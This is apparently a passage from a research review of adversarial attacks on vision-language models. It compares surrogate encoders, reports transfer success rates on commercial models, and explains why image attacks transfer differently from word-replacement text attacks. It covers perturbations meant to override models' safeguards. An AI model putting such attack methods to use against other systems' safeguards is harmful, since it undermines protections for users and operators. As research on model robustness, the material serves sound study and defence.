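The failures with text are harder to explain with a formula based on one image encoder. A perturbation can change the overall representation but leave the words legible, so the language model can still rely on them. In the formula's terms, the gradient of the answer may point in a different direction from the gradient of the encoder similarity.

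### Competing explanations for failure

Some studies attribute failed transfer to differences between representations. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks on LLaVA, an open model that uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder. Every attack worked best when the surrogate was that same encoder. When the surrogate was DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, the best success rate was 19.6%. The comparison exaggerates how well attacks transfer from a good surrogate, because using the target's own encoder is close to a white-box attack.

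*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compared CLIP surrogates with two open vision-language models using a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The surrogates and targets weren't most similar at the final layers, so an attack that matches only final representations may miss some of what the models share. But the score doesn't involve gradients, and two encoders can arrange ordinary images almost identically yet respond differently to small changes, as in the example of the two rippled losses with perpendicular gradients.

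Yuan and colleagues instead blame surrogate-specific noise in the gradient. With one surrogate instead of three, their attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. The drop is consistent with averaging cancelling this noise, but also with the single encoder having a poor representation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer also depends on the attack's goal, with images meant to override a model's safeguards transferring unreliably and images that cause misrecognition transferring well. They give two explanations for why misrecognition transfers. The attacks may act on low-level perceptual representations that models share, or they may act on semantic concepts. For the second explanation, they adjusted a random image toward a phrase describing a celebrity smoking, and a recognizable figure and fragments of the words appeared. At least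 in that case, the perturbation was partly a faint picture of the chosen content, which any good model might recognize.

### What success rates can't show

No one has directly tested these explanations on a closed model. A successful attack could result from good alignment, a large target gradient, curvature along the path or a lenient judge. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four weak attacks succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3, an open model, but at most 2% of the time on every other model, so the judge probably counted some successes on Gemma that had little to do with the perturbation.

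Success also varies widely between attacks on the same models. In the experiments on six commercial models, with a budget of 16/255 and the same surrogates, two older attacks had average success rates of 0.1% and 0.6%, while the optimal-transport attack averaged 75.0%. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that two models are poorly aligned. A pair of models has no single value of R, because R depends on the attack's objective and changes along the attack's path.

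Open targets would allow a better test, because their gradients can be computed at every step of an attack. The optimal-transport study and Yuan and colleagues each attacked six open targets, but both report only success rates and similarity ratings.

### Why the expansion is weaker for text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace a word with another word. Models represent each word or word fragment as a vector, so a replacement is a jump of fixed length r between two vectors. The first-order estimate can be wrong by up to βr²/2, and the attacker can't make r arbitrarily small. If β is 2, the error can reach 1 for a jump of length 1, compared with 0.01 for a change of length 0.1. Two language models may also divide text differently and use vectors of different lengths, so their gradients don't share coordinates and we can't compute the cosine between them.

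For these reasons, attacks on text often try replacements instead of following a gradient. The study of open caption-matching models includes attacks that change only the image and attacks that change only the text. The table shows how often each type of attack made the target stop ranking a correct caption first.

| Target and input changed | ALBEF as surrogate | TCL | CLIP transformer | CLIP convolutional |
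|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, image | 92.2% | 35.1% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| ALBEF, text | 11.9% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| CLIP transformer, image | 11.0% | 10.3% | 69.6% | 5.7% |
| CLIP transformer, text | 29.6% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 26.8% |

The choice of surrogate greatly affected how well image attacks transferred but had almost no effect on text attacks. Replacing an important word probably changes a caption's meaning for every model, so text attacks can transfer without any alignment between gradients.
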